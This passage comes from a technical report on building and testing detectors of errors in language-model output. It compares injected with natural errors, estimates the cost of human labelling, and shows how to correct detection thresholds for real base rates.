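They then ran the main detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 per system. In the synthetic test, it had wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct translations. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 correct translations, so the 51 and 70 flags for the two best systems could all be false alarms. Nobody labelled these translations, so the detector's precision on them is unknown.

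### Making injected errors more like natural ones

A builder can start by reading real model output, then inject the kinds of errors found in it. Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC's training data this way, and FactCC did far better on real summarisers' errors than the same model trained on FEVER. The two training sets differ in other ways, so the choice of errors may not account for the whole gain.

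Some types of natural error can be much more common than others. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how language models turn business problems into mathematical models and solver code. Experts labelled 6,292 real outputs using four broad categories of error. Mistakes in the objective, the quantity to maximise or minimise, made up under 4% of these labels, but 18 of the 83 error types the researchers listed. Injecting each type equally often would therefore greatly overrepresent mistakes in the objective.

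Using several models to write the errors should make an evaluator less dependent on one model's habits. The results from changing the error-writing model show how to test for this dependence, but none of these studies compared training on one model's errors with training on errors from several models.

### Adding natural errors to the training data

Another remedy is to train partly on text that models wrote without being told to make mistakes. Labels are the main expense, but cheaper ones from a language model may be good enough for training. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.643 when trained on labels from a language model and 0.663 when trained on human labels. EAVer, which also learned from machine-labelled natural errors, did well on a second, human-labelled benchmark.

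Those results show that training on natural errors can work, but not how many a builder should add to a set like LLM-Oasis, because none of the studies trained the same evaluator on injected errors both with and without natural ones. A simple experiment would be to replace 5%, 10% and 20% of the training passages with labelled model answers and test each resulting evaluator on natural errors from a model that contributed no training text.

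Semi-natural data could supply more errors for the same labelling effort. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the evidence from the model, which then produces many errors of its own. These errors will overrepresent guesses about missing information, so the builder still needs to include ordinary answers.

### A small natural gold set

Machine labels are much less safe for testing. Chen and colleagues found that a judge prompted with a few examples had an F1 of 0.929 against labels from a language model, but 0.692 against human labels. The judge and the labeller probably made many of the same mistakes, which were counted as correct in the first score.

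The rarer errors are, the larger a human-labelled set has to be. Measuring a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points takes 100 texts with errors. At the peer reviews' base rate of 1.7%, annotators would have to read about 5,800 texts to find that many. At TRIVIA+'s rate of 35%, they would need to read fewer than 300, but this would still cost almost $25,000 at JSFactCheckBench's price of roughly $85 per answer.

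TRIVIA+ has such a high error rate partly because its builders chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This reduces annotation work, but the set no longer shows how often errors occur in ordinary use. A builder can solve this by using an error-enriched sample to measure the catch rate and a few hundred randomly chosen texts to estimate the base rate and false-alarm rate. The enriched sample still needs several annotators per text, since individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time.

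Separate scores for correct, injected and natural examples make an evaluator's problems easier to locate. Li and colleagues report all three for OptArgus, which wrongly flagged 14.7% of 484 correct examples, ranked the right broad category first for 76.7% of 1,266 injected errors, and had an F1 of 0.617 for detecting natural errors. The last two scores use different metrics, and OptArgus relies on prompts instead of training on the injected set, so the difference between them doesn't show how much performance drops when an evaluator trained on injected errors is tested on natural ones. Measuring that drop would require the same metric on both sets.

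The natural examples should also come from a dataset that played no part in training or tuning. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends this even for methods that need no training, because they often have settings tuned on a particular dataset.

### Resetting the threshold

An evaluator trained on a half-and-half mix will usually overestimate the chance of an error in real text. If it returns a well-calibrated probability p for balanced data, a builder can correct the odds for the real base rate π:

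**Corrected odds of an error = p / (1 − p) × π / (1 − π)**

Suppose the evaluator gives a review a 90% chance of containing an error, or odds of 9 to 1. A base rate of 1.7% is equivalent to odds of 0.0173, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0173, or 0.16, a probability of about 13%. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should flag a review only when its original probability exceeds 98.3%. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 85%.

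The correction assumes that natural errors receive the same range of scores as injected ones. If they receive lower scores, a stricter threshold will miss many of them, so the builder has to check the new threshold on natural examples. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke recommend recalibrating on labelled natural translations for this reason, but had none to test this on.

A stricter threshold can't separate errors from correct text that receives the same scores. For such cases, *HalluPeer* suggests a second check by a person or a stronger model. In its test, the second checker would have had to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. But if that checker were Claude Opus 4.7 and gave the same verdicts as before, it would flag only 17 of the 20 errors, no more than it found when it read every review.
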